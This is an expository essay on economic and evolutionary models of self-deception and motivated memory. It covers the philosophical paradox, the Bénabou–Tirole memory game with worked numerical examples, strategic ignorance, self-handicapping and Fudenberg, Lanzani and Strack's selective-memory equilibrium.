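# Motivated Memory and Self-Deception: Models from Economics and Evolutionary Theory

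## What self-deception is and what a model of it must explain

Self-deception is holding a false or biased belief because of a motive, when one has, or once had, the information to know better. Philosophers have long argued over what it is, and a few have denied that it is possible. Psychologists have tried to produce it in the laboratory. Since the 1980s economists and evolutionary biologists have asked why an agent would end up with false beliefs about itself, and some have built formal models to answer the question.

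A student gets a bad mark on a test in October. In December a friend asks how the course is going, and she says it is going well. She remembers her two good essays but not the test. If she forgot it because she wishes it had not happened, this is motivated memory, which means remembering welcome information more often than unwelcome information because of a wish to believe. She might instead remember the mark and explain it away by saying that the examiner was harsh or that she had slept badly. That is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. Either habit can leave her overconfident, rating her ability or her chances higher than the evidence supports. But if she misread the mark, or forgot it as she forgets most everyday events, she is simply mistaken, because the error did not come from a wish to believe.

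An observer can sometimes tell self-deception from an honest mistake. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) give three signs that a belief is motivated. First, the direction of the bias depends on what is useful, so an athlete who would train less if he thought himself gifted may attribute his past wins to luck. Second, intelligence does not remove the bias. In studies they cite, people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking made fewer self-serving errors than others on neutral questions, but more on climate change and gun control. Third, people get angry when someone challenges the belief, whereas a person who was only confused would welcome the extra data.

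### The paradox

In an ordinary lie, one person knows the truth and gets another to believe something false. In self-deception, the same person is both deceiver and deceived. Jean-Paul Sartre, who called the condition bad faith, says in a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes that as deceiver I must know the truth that is hidden from me as the one deceived. The student must know about the mark to hide it, but must not know about it to be fooled. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026), in *‘A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis’*, read Sartre as holding that I hide the truth from myself without knowing that I am hiding anything.

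The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) separates two puzzles. The static puzzle is how anyone can be in a state of believing something and its opposite at once. The dynamic puzzle is how the process of deceiving oneself can work when the person knows it is a trick.

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim accepted the two beliefs and moved one of them out of sight. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), give their 1979 definition as three criteria:

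1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. The person is not aware of holding one of them.
3. A motive explains the lack of awareness.

(A 1978 version lists holding both beliefs at the same time as a separate condition.) Their evidence came from voice recordings. Some subjects said a voice was not their own, while their skin responses looked like those of people who recognise themselves. The researchers treated the spoken answer as a sign of one belief and the skin response as a sign of the other.

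In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) did not think these bodily reactions showed two beliefs. The body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to form a belief about whose voice it is, and another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. More broadly, he argues that self-deception does not require a second belief. On his account, a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, she treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what she wants, that treatment causes the belief, and the evidence she has points the other way. He offers these as sufficient conditions, not a full definition, and he later added two more to meet his critics.

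His best example is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. This difference was much smaller among men, whom the article did not threaten, and it disappeared among women when the article described a milder danger. The heavy caffeine users among the women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully. Either could explain the result without assuming that they first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

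Critics reply that this account understates the discomfort of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, ignores her teacher's email and feels a flash of dread when she thinks of opening it. Her dread is hard to explain if she simply believes that all is well. Mele answers that suspicion is enough to explain it, because Ellen can believe she is doing well and still think there is a fair chance that she is not. This seems right for most cases, though perhaps not for people whose behaviour gives every sign that they know the truth.

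Mele's version is easier to model because a model can specify both a motive and a biased handling of evidence. Some philosophers instead resolve the paradox by spreading the self-deception over time. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an official destroys the records of her crimes and plants false ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later, she sincerely believes the false file. She never holds both beliefs at once. Bénabou and Tirole's memory model works in much the same way, with selective recall in place of destroyed records. The approach fits less well when self-deception seems instantaneous, as when an author decides that his paper is excellent while reading a fair and damning review.

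### The cold-water experiment

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tried to observe people deceiving themselves. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to the Stanford University News Service, the volunteers thought the study was about heart rate. Between the two immersions, the experimenters told one group that people with the better of two types of heart can stand more cold water after exercise, and told the other group that such people can stand less.

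Keeping an arm in cold water does not change what type of heart a person has. But most people's tolerance for the cold shifted in the direction they had just learned was a sign of a healthy heart, and most denied trying to change it. They took the result as evidence that their hearts were healthy, even though they had produced it themselves.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts the behaviour but rejects the unconscious belief. He argues that the students acted as they did because they wanted a healthy heart and thought a longer (or shorter) immersion would be a sign of one. A later study, *Effort denial in self-deception*, takes a middle position, in which people are unsure how much of their pain tolerance they control and shift their belief towards whichever explanation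 suits them. In its first experiment, women changed their pain tolerance to produce good evidence about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of effort went in the opposite direction. There is fairly good evidence for motivated behaviour followed by seemingly sincere denial, but only weak evidence for two contradictory beliefs, which the models do not need.

### Why believe it, and by what means

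Economists divide the problem into a demand side and a supply side. The demand side consists of the reasons an agent gains from a biased belief. Bénabou and Tirole name three. A good opinion of oneself is pleasant, and it motivates effort, since a student who thinks she cannot pass may not bother to revise. It may also make it easier to convince others of one's ability. The pleasure need not come from beliefs about oneself. Anticipatory utility is pleasure or pain felt now from what one expects later, such as the student's dread of failing in June.

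The supply side is the means of producing the belief. She can avoid the information by never collecting the marked test. Bénabou and Tirole cite a similar case, in which people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. If she has already received the news, she can forget it or reinterpret it until it no longer hurts. She can also act to create favourable evidence, as the cold-water volunteers did.

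Bénabou and Tirole are unconvinced by the simpler explanation that evolution gave everyone a fixed bias toward thinking well of themselves, because overconfidence varies across tasks and over time, and many people underrate themselves. People also work hard to defend their self-image when something threatens it, which would be odd if the bias were automatic.

### The tools

Several of the models rest on four ideas, and the student can illustrate all of them. The numbers are invented.

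An agent can use **Bayes' rule** to work out how far to change a belief given new evidence. The rule weights each possible explanation by how common it was beforehand and by how likely it was to produce that evidence. Suppose the student gets a bad mark on half her tests, and her recall probability (λ), the chance that she later remembers bad news, is also one half. Over 100 tests she gets 50 bad marks and forgets 25 of them. She therefore remembers no bad mark for 75 tests, and on 50 of those she didn't get one. Her memory reliability (r), the chance that there was no bad news given that she remembers none, is 50/75, or two thirds.

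To do this calculation she needs metacognition, meaning knowledge that her own memory is selective. Charles Darwin, for example, had noticed that he forgot unfavourable facts more readily than favourable ones, so he wrote down at once any fact that went against his results.

Suppose that, if she revises, her chance of passing the course is 77% when there was no bad mark and 53% when there was. When she remembers no bad mark, she puts her chance at 69%. This is too high on the 25 occasions when she has forgotten one and too low on the 50 when there was none. On the other 25 occasions, she remembers the mark and correctly says 53%. Her average estimate over all 100 occasions is therefore 65%, which is the true average. More generally, a Bayesian with a selective memory can be wrong most of the time, but her errors average out to zero.

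**Present bias** means giving extra weight to the present. Suppose passing an exam is worth 100 points to the student, revising takes effort equivalent to 50 points, and she will fail if she doesn't revise. Two weeks before the evening she plans to revise, both the effort and the reward are in the future, so she wants to revise if her chance of passing is above 50%. On the evening itself the effort is immediate, and she multiplies the later reward by β. If β is 0.9, she revises only if her chance is above about 56%. Suppose a bad mark leaves her chance at 53%. Her earlier self wants her to revise because the expected reward of 53 points exceeds the effort of 50, but her later self values that reward at only 47.7 points and won't revise. Her earlier self would therefore like her later self to be more optimistic about her chances.

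*Temptation* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, who found no present bias in choices about money and an average β between 0.90 and 0.99 in tasks that took real effort. At 0.99 the later self revises above 50.5%, so the two selves disagree about almost nothing. Present bias varies considerably with context, but these averages suggest that the motivational reason for self-deception matters mainly to people whose prospects are close to the margin.

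**A game between an earlier and a later self** treats the two selves as separate players. Self 0 sees the October mark and decides whether to remember or forget it. Self 1 knows only what she remembers, and decides whether to revise. Suppose Self 1 trusts her memory. If she remembers no bad mark, she puts her chance at 77% and revises. When the mark was bad, Self 0 reckons that this revision gains her 53 − 50 = 3 points, compared with 0 if she had remembered the mark, so she forgets it (assuming that forgetting itself loses her no points).

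Even if Self 1 knows that Self 0 does this every time, the trick still works, because she does not know whether it was played on this occasion. An empty memory then carries no information, so she puts her chance at the average, 65%. Since 0.9 × 65 is 58.5, which is still more than 50, she revises anyway.

An **equilibrium** is a pair of habits, one for each self, where neither self would do better by changing only her own. In one equilibrium, one self buries every bad mark and the other revises whenever she can't recall one. There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the student instead chooses a harder exam, which is worth 200 points and takes effort equivalent to 90 points. She passes it 70% of the time if there was no bad mark and 20% of the time if there was.

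- If Self 1 trusts her memory and finds no bad mark there, she takes the harder exam. Burying a bad mark would now cost Self 0 dearly (40 − 90 = −50), so she keeps it in view, and the trust is justified.
- If Self 1 assumes that Self 0 buries every bad mark, she puts her chance in the harder exam at 45% and takes the ordinary one. Burying a bad mark gains 3 points, as before, so Self 0 goes on doing it, and the distrust is justified.

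The student has the same abilities whether she is honest with herself or in denial. Counting effort and reward without present bias, she averages 25 points when honest and 15 in denial, yet neither self can escape denial by changing only her own habit. Bénabou and Tirole (2001) call such outcomes self-traps in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*. They also point out that each self in the model reasons correctly and does the best she can, while the person made up of those selves does neither.

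Any model of self-deception must explain who gains from the false belief and why the agent does not see through it, even though she has or had the evidence and may know her own habits. In this example, the earlier self gains, but only when the later self would otherwise give up too soon.

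## Forgetting bad news to keep oneself motivated: the Bénabou–Tirole memory game

A student who makes herself forget a bad mark so that she will keep revising is playing a simple version of a game that Bénabou and Tirole described in 2002. In their version, she can make a bad memory more or less likely to come back, usually with some effort, instead of only keeping or erasing it. She also doesn't know in advance how hard the work will be. With these two changes, we can work out how much she will forget and whether forgetting helps her.

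### The model step by step

At date 0, Self 0 may get bad news about her ability. At date 1, Self 1 decides whether to work, and at date 2 the work succeeds or fails. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If she doesn't work, she gets nothing and spends no effort. Her ability, θ, is the chance that her work succeeds.

Self 0 receives bad news with probability 1 − q and then expects her ability to be θL. With probability q she hears nothing, which counts as good news, and she expects the higher value θH.

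After bad news, Self 0 chooses the probability λ that Self 1 will remember it. Memory has a natural rate of recall, and moving away from it in either direction lowers Self 0's utility by M(λ). Going over a bad mark repeatedly takes effort, and so does avoiding everyone who might mention it. Because Self 0 can lose a memory but cannot invent one, Self 1 can be sure that any bad mark she remembers was real, and she only has to be suspicious when she remembers nothing.

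If Self 1 remembers nothing, she works out the reliability of her memory by Bayes' rule:

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

Her estimate of her own ability is then

θ(r) = rθH + (1 − r)θL

If she never forgets bad news, r is 1 and her estimate is θH. If she always forgets it, r falls to q, and she learns nothing from an empty memory that she didn't know before date 0.

Finally, Self 1 sees the cost of the work, c, which comes from a known distribution Φ. Because of present bias she works only if c is below β times her estimate. Self 0 would like her to work whenever c is below her true expected ability. (The original also has an ordinary discount factor δ. Setting it to 1 keeps the formulas short.)

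The model requires bad news to become harder to recall than good news, but people don't need to be able to delete memories at will. Bénabou and Tirole point out that it works just as well if the student avoids reminders, or picks a quarrel that distracts her from a criticism. She must also lose track of why she did these things. For example, she may remember drinking a lot of wine on the evening of the test, but not how much of it she drank in order to forget.

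Now suppose the news was bad. If Self 1 remembers it, she works when c is below βθL. If she has forgotten it, she works when c is below βθ(r), which is higher. Forgetting therefore matters only when the cost lies between those two limits, and there it can help or hurt:

- For costs between βθL and θL, the work is worth doing in Self 0's eyes, but a Self 1 who knew the truth would have skipped it. This is the gain from confidence.
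- For costs between θL and βθ(r), Self 1 takes on work that even Self 0 thinks she should leave alone. This is the loss from overconfidence.

Put together, the incentive to forget is

β × [ ∫ (θL − c) dΦ(c) from βθL to θL − ∫ (c − θL) dΦ(c) from θL to βθ(r) ]

Self 0 weighs this against the cost M(λ). The β in front reflects Self 0's own present bias, which gives less weight to everything after date 0. It scales both terms equally, so the payoffs below omit it. If βθ(r) is below θL, there is no overconfidence, and the gain stops at βθ(r).

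If Self 1 believed whatever she was told, Self 0 would inflate Self 1's estimate of her ability only to θL/β, just enough to cancel the present bias. This fits a common view among psychologists that a moderate illusion about oneself is best. But Self 0 can't choose the estimate. She can only leave Self 1 with no memory of the news, and how Self 1 interprets that depends on how often she thinks Self 0 suppresses bad news.

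In equilibrium, Self 0 chooses the best recall probability given how much Self 1 trusts her own memory, and Self 1's trust is correct given how often Self 0 forgets.

### A worked example

Let θL be 0.4, θH be 0.8 and q be 0.5. Let every cost between 0 and 1 be equally likely, and let forgetting be free. The two integrals are now just the areas of triangles. The gain from confidence is (1 − β)²θL²/2 and the loss from overconfidence is (βθ(r) − θL)²/2, so forgetting pays whenever

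β < 2θL / (θ(r) + θL)

A student who always remembers bad marks trusts an empty memory completely. When she remembers none, she puts her ability at 0.8, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If her β is above that, Self 0 doesn't want to hide anything, so honesty is an equilibrium. If it is below, Self 0 starts forgetting bad marks, and her trust is no longer justified.

If she always forgets them instead, her estimate stays at the average of 0.6 when she remembers nothing, and the formula gives 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. Denial is an equilibrium as long as β is at most 0.8.

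So below 0.67 denial is the only equilibrium, and above 0.8 honesty is. Between the two, both are possible, along with a third in which she forgets some of her bad marks. At β = 0.75 they look like this:

| | Denial | Partial forgetting | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall probability λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Memory reliability r | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Estimate of ability with no bad news in mind | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
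| Highest cost she then accepts | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gain from confidence if Self 0 hides bad news | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss from overconfidence if Self 0 hides bad news | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Average payoff when the news was bad | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Average payoff when there was no bad news | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| Average payoff overall | 0.169 | 0.175 | 0.188 |

The gain from confidence is the same in every column, but the loss from overconfidence depends on how much the student trusts her memory. This makes both remembering and hiding bad marks self-reinforcing habits. A student who trusts her memory reacts strongly when she recalls no bad mark, and will accept work costing up to 0.6 when her true chance of success is only 0.4. Hiding a bad mark from her would be too risky, so Self 0 doesn't. A student who knows that she always forgets bad marks reacts weakly and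 accepts costs only up to 0.45, so hiding one from her is fairly safe.

Partial forgetting seems to me a precarious way to live, because Self 0 is indifferent between hiding bad news and remembering it. If Self 1 trusted her memory slightly more, Self 0 would stop hiding it altogether.

Bénabou and Tirole prove that the pattern holds generally when forgetting takes no effort. People with little present bias remember their bad news, people with a lot of it forget all their bad news, and in between there are three equilibria. This leads to the testable prediction that selective memory should be more common among people with weaker willpower.

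The result therefore depends heavily on how present-biased people are. At the averages that Imai, Rutter and Camerer found for real effort, the student in the example is always honest. Denial can survive at a β of 0.95, near the middle of the range of those averages, but only if the bad news is mild. With θL still at 0.4, θH could be no higher than about 0.48. So with evenly spread costs and ordinary willpower, the motive to keep oneself working can explain forgetting a slightly disappointing mark but not a disastrous one.

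### How most people can overrate themselves

The rule that a Bayesian's errors average out to zero also holds in *Memory Manipulation* (2026), where an outsider interferes with what someone else recalls. The outsider can change particular beliefs, but not the average belief. The rule seems to conflict with surveys in which nearly everyone claims to be better than average. In one, 94% of college professors rated themselves above their average colleague.

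In their 2001 chapter, Bénabou and Tirole show that there is no contradiction. Two thirds of their imaginary population get bad news, and three quarters of those forget it. In a group of 12, eight get bad news and six of them forget it. Ten people then have no memory of bad news, which is accurate for the four who never got any, so r is 0.4.

With the abilities from the worked example, the true average in the group is 0.53. All ten people with an empty memory put themselves at 0.56, so ten out of 12 think they are above average. The six who forgot overrate themselves by 0.16 each, and the four who never had bad news underrate themselves by 0.24 each. Each set of errors adds up to 0.96, so they cancel. If slightly more people forgot, a majority would overrate themselves. The remaining two remember their bad news and correctly place themselves below average. Bénabou and Tirole compare them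 to the depressed subjects in some experiments, who judged themselves more realistically than other people did.

This explains how many people can think they are above average, but it is much less good at explaining how far above average they think they are. For 94% of this population to rate themselves above average, people would have to forget about 91% of their bad news. An empty memory would then mean very little, and each of them would claim an ability of 0.54 against a true average of 0.53. If the professors thought they were a good deal better than their colleagues, forgetting by perfect Bayesians cannot be the whole story. (Some of them may also have been trying to impress the interviewer.)

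### When denial pays

In the worked example, denial helps by a little under 0.004 after bad news. But it causes a loss of about 0.041 when there was no bad news, because the student no longer believes her own success. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything, who can never be sure that she really did well. Self 0 ignores this loss when she hides a bad mark, because she decides after the bad news has arrived and the loss arises only when there is none.

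When the effort required is evenly distributed, denial always does more harm than good. But suppose the effort is 0.35 on nine occasions out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth, with β still at 0.75. An honest student always works when there was no bad news and never works when there was, because even 0.35 is then more than she will accept. Her average payoff is 0.218. A student in denial works whenever the effort is 0.35 and never when it is 0.5, whatever the news was, and her average payoff is 0.225. Denial now gives the higher payoff because the self-doubt it causes makes a difference only one time in ten.

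If the demanding occasions come up one time in four, honesty would again be better than denial, at 0.206 against 0.188, but denial is still the only equilibrium. A student who had been honest until now would gain by hiding her next bad mark, so she can't stay honest just by deciding to. At β = 0.75 in the original example, honesty is also an equilibrium, and she may simply be stuck in the wrong one. Bénabou and Tirole take no position on whether people manage to move from one to the other.

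Their Proposition 4 gives a general condition for the case where forgetting is free. Let φ(c) be the density of costs, meaning how common each level of cost is. Forgetting all bad news is better on average than remembering it all if, at every cost,

−d ln φ(c) / d ln c > (2 − β) / (1 − β)

The left-hand side is the percentage by which the density falls when the cost rises by 1%. At β = 0.75 it has to be more than 5, and at β = 0.9 more than 11. If the inequality is reversed at every cost, honesty is better. If it holds at some costs and not others, the proposition doesn't determine whether honesty is better.

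Bénabou and Tirole conclude that positive thinking can help when tasks are very difficult and willpower is weak. The claim about willpower follows directly, since a lower β makes the condition easier to meet. The claim about difficulty is looser, because doubling every cost, for example, would make all the tasks harder without changing how fast the density falls. The result depends on how often the student meets tasks that she would take on if she trusted her good news but turns down because she doesn't.

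When forgetting is free, Self 0 is never better off with partial forgetting than with honesty. In the partial-forgetting equilibrium, she is indifferent between hiding bad news and remembering it, so she gains nothing by hiding it, and the self-doubt remains.

### People who only half suspect their memory

Few people apply Bayes' rule to their own forgetfulness. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this with a parameter π, which measures how far Self 1 takes her own forgetting into account:

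r = q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ))

At π = 1 she is fully Bayesian, as in the basic model. At π = 0 she treats having no memory of bad news as proof that there was none, so r is always 1. Bénabou and Tirole find that the main results hold as long as π is above some critical level.

In the worked example with β = 0.75, that level is 0.5. Below it, denial stops being an equilibrium because a naive Self 1 is too easy to fool. She would treat an empty memory as proof of high ability and take on far too much, so Self 0 tells her the truth.

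With stronger present bias, naivety makes denial more attractive. At β = 0.6, Self 0 hides bad news whether or not Self 1 is naive. A full Bayesian in denial averages 0.151, against 0.168 if she could be honest. A completely naive student averages 0.173, because she gets the extra motivation after bad news and never doubts her good news. Bénabou and Tirole argue more generally that without any self-knowledge, self-deception would be easy and would make the people who practised it better off on average. They think people with no self-knowledge are implausible, since someone who keeps hiding bad news from herself will probably notice the habit eventually. Complete naivety also does more damage when someone has to learn from a long run of distorted memories, which a student in this three-date game never does.

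With naivety, errors also no longer have to cancel. At π = 0.5, a student who forgets all her bad news overrates herself by 0.27 after bad news and underrates herself by 0.13 when there was none. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, keeps the same parameter and notes that, with enough naivety, people underreact to bad news and underreact less, or not at all, to good news. The version of the model with modest naivety seems the most believable, because it allows overconfidence on average while people can still doubt themselves.

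### Making it harder to forget

A student who knows she is prone to denial can try to protect herself, for example by adopting Darwin's rule of writing down unwelcome facts, which in the model makes them harder to forget. At β = 0.6, a record she could not ignore would raise her average payoff from 0.151 to 0.168, even though it would sometimes leave her discouraged. She has to adopt the rule in advance because Self 0, once she has seen a bad mark, would rather not write it down. This may be why Darwin made his notes at once.

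Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can also keep the facts for her, by bringing up incidents she would prefer to leave alone. A therapist can also help someone who is stuck in the wrong equilibrium by showing her that a more honest one is possible. She may then not need a permanent record, because once she trusts her memory she no longer has a reason to tamper with it.

In the 2001 chapter, Bénabou and Tirole argue that past feelings are the easiest memories to distort, since nobody else can check them. Outcomes such as marks are harder to forget, and a person's own significant actions are harder still, because they tend to leave traces.

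Even a very small cost of forgetting can make honesty the only equilibrium. In one version of the model, remembering is free and forgetting has a cost of −a ln λ (leaving out a constant), so the cost of forgetting everything is infinite. With the numbers of the worked example and β = 0.75, honesty becomes the only equilibrium once a is above about 0.0005. Just below that limit, there is still an equilibrium in which the student remembers only 29% of her bad marks. The cost of keeping her recall that low is about 0.0006, compared with an expected payoff of about 0.13. A slight increase in the cost could therefore take her from forgetting most of her bad marks to remembering all of them. At β = 0.6, the limit is about 0.006, more than ten times as high.

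The same reasoning can work against her. When very demanding work is rare enough that denying bad news would help her, a student who finds it hard to forget may stay honest with herself and end up worse off.

### Avoiding the news altogether

The student might also arrange never to get the news. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person deciding how much to consume of something that affects her future welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but she can find out for free. If she can't commit herself to future choices, she may stop learning on purpose. Bénabou and Tirole give smoking as an example. Studies suggest that most people overestimate its health risks, so someone who is afraid she will start smoking has a reason not to look up the real figures.

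A small example shows how free information can do harm. Suppose work has a disutility of 0.5, success is worth 1 and β is 0.75, so that Self 1 works only if she thinks her chance of success is above 0.67. Her true chance is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.85. If she doesn't know which, she puts it at 0.7 and works. If she learns that it is 0.55, she gives up, even though working would still have a net expected value of 0.05 to Self 0. Since she would work at 0.85 either way, learning the truth lowers Self 0's expected utility by 0.025.

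This would change if the lower value were 0.3 and came up one time in four. She would then put her chance at about 0.71 and work without the information, so learning the truth might save her from a real mistake. It would also change if she were so unsure of herself that she wouldn't work without good news. Information could then only help, and she might even look for very hard tasks because success would be strong evidence of her ability.

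Avoiding news is safer than forgetting it, because a person chooses ignorance before she knows what the news is and so takes into account the good news she might miss. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better than the one in which the person learns everything, but the same is not guaranteed for selective forgetting.

People also avoid information for less admirable reasons. In the *Strategic self-ignorance* experiment, 58% of subjects ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. They seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to indulge, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer uses it for self-control. We can't tell which motive someone has just from seeing her turn down free information.

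### Spoiling the test

If the student can't avoid a test, she can make its result meaningless, which psychologists call self-handicapping. In some experiments, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. Other people drink the night before an exam, or pick a goal so ambitious that failing at it reveals little about their ability.

In the model, this is a way to stay ignorant. The student who stands to lose 0.025 from learning her true chance would accept an immediate loss of up to about 0.019 (0.025 multiplied by β) to avoid learning it. The more present-biased she is, the more likely she is to think this worthwhile.

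Psychologists disagree about whether people with high or low self-esteem handicap themselves more. Bénabou and Tirole think this disagreement is to be expected, because a confident person has more to lose from bad news but is also less likely to get any. They suggest that researchers measure present bias instead of self-esteem. Their model leaves out the obvious motive of having an excuse to offer others, and people handicap themselves more in public, where they can use that excuse.

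### Playing down success

So far the student has wanted to think well of herself because ability makes effort more useful. Sometimes, though, ability replaces effort. Suppose an exam is pass or fail, and revising raises a strong student's chance of passing from 90% to 95%, but a weak student's from 40% to 70%. A student who thinks she is strong has little reason to revise, so Self 0 would now like her to forget her good marks or attribute them to easy questions. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism, and the memory game can model it by swapping the roles of good and bad news.

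Bénabou and Tirole see a way to test why people deceive themselves. If people do it for motivation, they should overrate their ability when ability makes effort more effective and underrate it when ability can replace effort. There is no obvious reason for this switch if they do it because a good self-image is pleasant. An experimenter could reward similar people under each of these conditions and compare what they remember about their own performance.

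The test is not fully decisive, because the pleasure account can also explain defensive pessimism. Some people may keep their expectations low so that success comes as a pleasant surprise. Bénabou and Tirole admit that psychology gives little guidance on how pleasure depends on self-image. A reversal that closely followed the type of reward would still favour the motivation account, since a taste for pleasant surprises should not depend much on whether an exam is graded pass-fail.

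Even without present bias, people can forget bad news because pleasant expectations feel good. In Bénabou's version of the game, Self 1 feels hope or dread about date 2, and Self 0 hides bad news to spare her the dread. Trust now has a different effect, because the more Self 1 believes an empty memory, the more it comforts her. If her pleasure rises in proportion to her expectations and she is a full Bayesian, denial doesn't increase her pleasure on average. She gains comfort after bad news but loses exactly as much by doubting good news, and any bad decisions that result leave her worse off. Denial can benefit her overall if she is somewhat naive, or if each further rise in her hopes adds less pleasure than the one before.

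Later models make the two motives harder to separate. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reviews a model by Chew and colleagues in which people can also invent good news. If self-image matters enough to them, self-deception is always possible, even for people with no present bias. Because invented good news makes it less useful to forget bad news, stronger present bias no longer always means more forgetting. A study that found no link between willpower and selective memory would therefore count against the 2002 model, but not against every model in which people forget to stay motivated.

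## Trusting a selective memory: learning when forgetting goes unnoticed

In the memory game, the student usually knows or half suspects that she hides bad news from herself. In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) study someone who has no such suspicion. She remembers some experiences more readily than others and draws conclusions as if these were the only ones she had. She also doesn't choose what to forget. They take her pattern of forgetting as given and work out what she will believe and do in the long run.

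### How the model works

In each period the agent sees a signal, such as the subject of today's test, then takes an action and sees an outcome. The probability of each outcome depends only on the signal and the action. These probabilities never change, but she doesn't know them. When she next chooses, she remembers each past experience with a probability that can depend on what happened and on her present situation. She applies Bayes' rule to the experiences she remembers and takes the action that looks best for the current period.

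Suppose the student always remembers passing a test but remembers failures only with recall probability λ. If her true pass rate is p, in the long run she believes that it is

p / (p + (1 − p)λ)

With p and λ both at 0.5, this is 0.67. Over 1,000 tests she passes 500 and remembers them all, but she remembers only about 250 of her 500 failures, so she seems to have passed 500 of 750 tests. The value she arrives at depends only on the relative chances of recall, so she would also reach 0.67 if she remembered 80% of her passes and 40% of her failures. Someone who forgot both equally often would still learn the truth, but more slowly.

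More experience doesn't help, because her memory filters each new batch of tests in the same way. After 12 tests she remembers about six passes and three failures, and after 12,000 she remembers about 6,000 passes and 3,000 failures. Her estimate stays the same, but she becomes more confident in it.

Losing money doesn't help either. Say that before each test she can stake 60 points to win back 100 if she passes. At a true pass rate of 50% this is a bad bet, but she thinks her chance is 67%, so she takes it every time and is 10,000 points down after 1,000 tests. In the tests she remembers, though, she won 40 points 500 times and lost 60 points 250 times, which puts her 5,000 points ahead. (A look at her bank balance would tell her that something was wrong, but the model has no bank balance.)

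To define the equilibrium, Fudenberg and colleagues first look for the theories that best fit what the agent remembers. With a single signal, these are the theories that maximise

Σ m(y) p\*(y) log p(y)

Here p\*(y) is the true probability of outcome y given what she does, m(y) is her chance of remembering it, and p(y) is its probability under the theory. A way of acting is a **selective-memory equilibrium** if every action in it is the best choice for someone who believes some mixture of these best-fitting theories. For the student, the best-fitting theory is a pass rate of 0.67, and the best response to it is always to bet.

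Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down at all, it settles on a selective-memory equilibrium. It is certain to settle if the same theory fits best whatever she does and that theory makes one action clearly best after each signal. The student meets this condition, since betting doesn't affect her marks. Otherwise she may go round in circles, because the results of one action can make a second look better and the results of the second can make the first look better. The first result also holds if memory works like a notebook, where she either records an experience at once and keeps it for good or loses it for ever. (False notes can last too: in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an AI agent built taller towers after researchers erased a false belief from its memory file.)

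This goes some way towards explaining the college professors, because a whole population of unsuspecting agents can overrate itself by a wide margin.

### Blaming a partner

The error can also spread to beliefs about other people. Suppose the student and a partner each do half the work on a series of joint projects. Both have a true success rate of 0.5, so half of the projects succeed. She remembers the projects accurately but puts her own rate at 0.67. She can then explain the overall rate of 0.5 only by putting her partner's at 0.33.

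She may then take over more of the work. If her share rises to 70%, the projects still succeed half the time, but she now has to put her partner's success rate at 0.11 to explain this. The less her partner does, the worse she has to think he is to account for the disappointing results. Fudenberg and colleagues show that when she can choose how much to delegate, this feedback leads her to delegate less and less until her behaviour settles.

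### The same belief by other routes

Someone with a perfect memory could also end up at 0.67 if she had been certain from the start that this was her pass rate. Economists call learning with a model that rules out the truth misspecified learning. The standard solution is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent takes the best action according to whichever of her wrong theories best fits the data. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, each kind of equilibrium can reproduce the other, provided that one action is clearly best and the wrong theory doesn't predict anything impossible. To reproduce the effect of a wrong theory, they make each outcome more or less memorable in proportion to how much the theory overstates its probability.

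The two students respond differently when the environment changes. If the tests became harder and the true pass rate fell to 0.2, the forgetful student would eventually lower her estimate to 0.33, while the dogmatic one would stay at 0.67. Managers are often told to wrap criticism in praise. If praise made failures less painful to remember and raised λ from 0.5 to 0.8, the forgetful student's estimate would fall from 0.67 to 0.56, but praise about something else would not change the dogmatic student's estimate. However, the forgetful student is less likely to discover her mistake, because what she remembers always fits something she thought possible, whereas the dogmatic student may eventually notice that her results don't fit her theory.

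A third student keeps a full record of her marks but finds an excuse for each failure and counts it as half a failure. She also ends up at 0.67, but through motivated reasoning instead of motivated memory. Her confidence falls a little after every failure, whereas the forgetful student's can rise after one if she happens to recall fewer old failures that day. The more direct way to tell the two mechanisms apart is to ask people both what they remember and what they believe.

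### Which of these biases are motivated

The model leaves open why the student forgets her failures. A wish to believe probably explains some of the patterns that Fudenberg and colleagues study, such as forgetting results that reflect badly on oneself or choices that turned out worse than the alternative. Other patterns don't need a motive. For instance, people may remember whatever fits their initial theory, even if that theory is unflattering.

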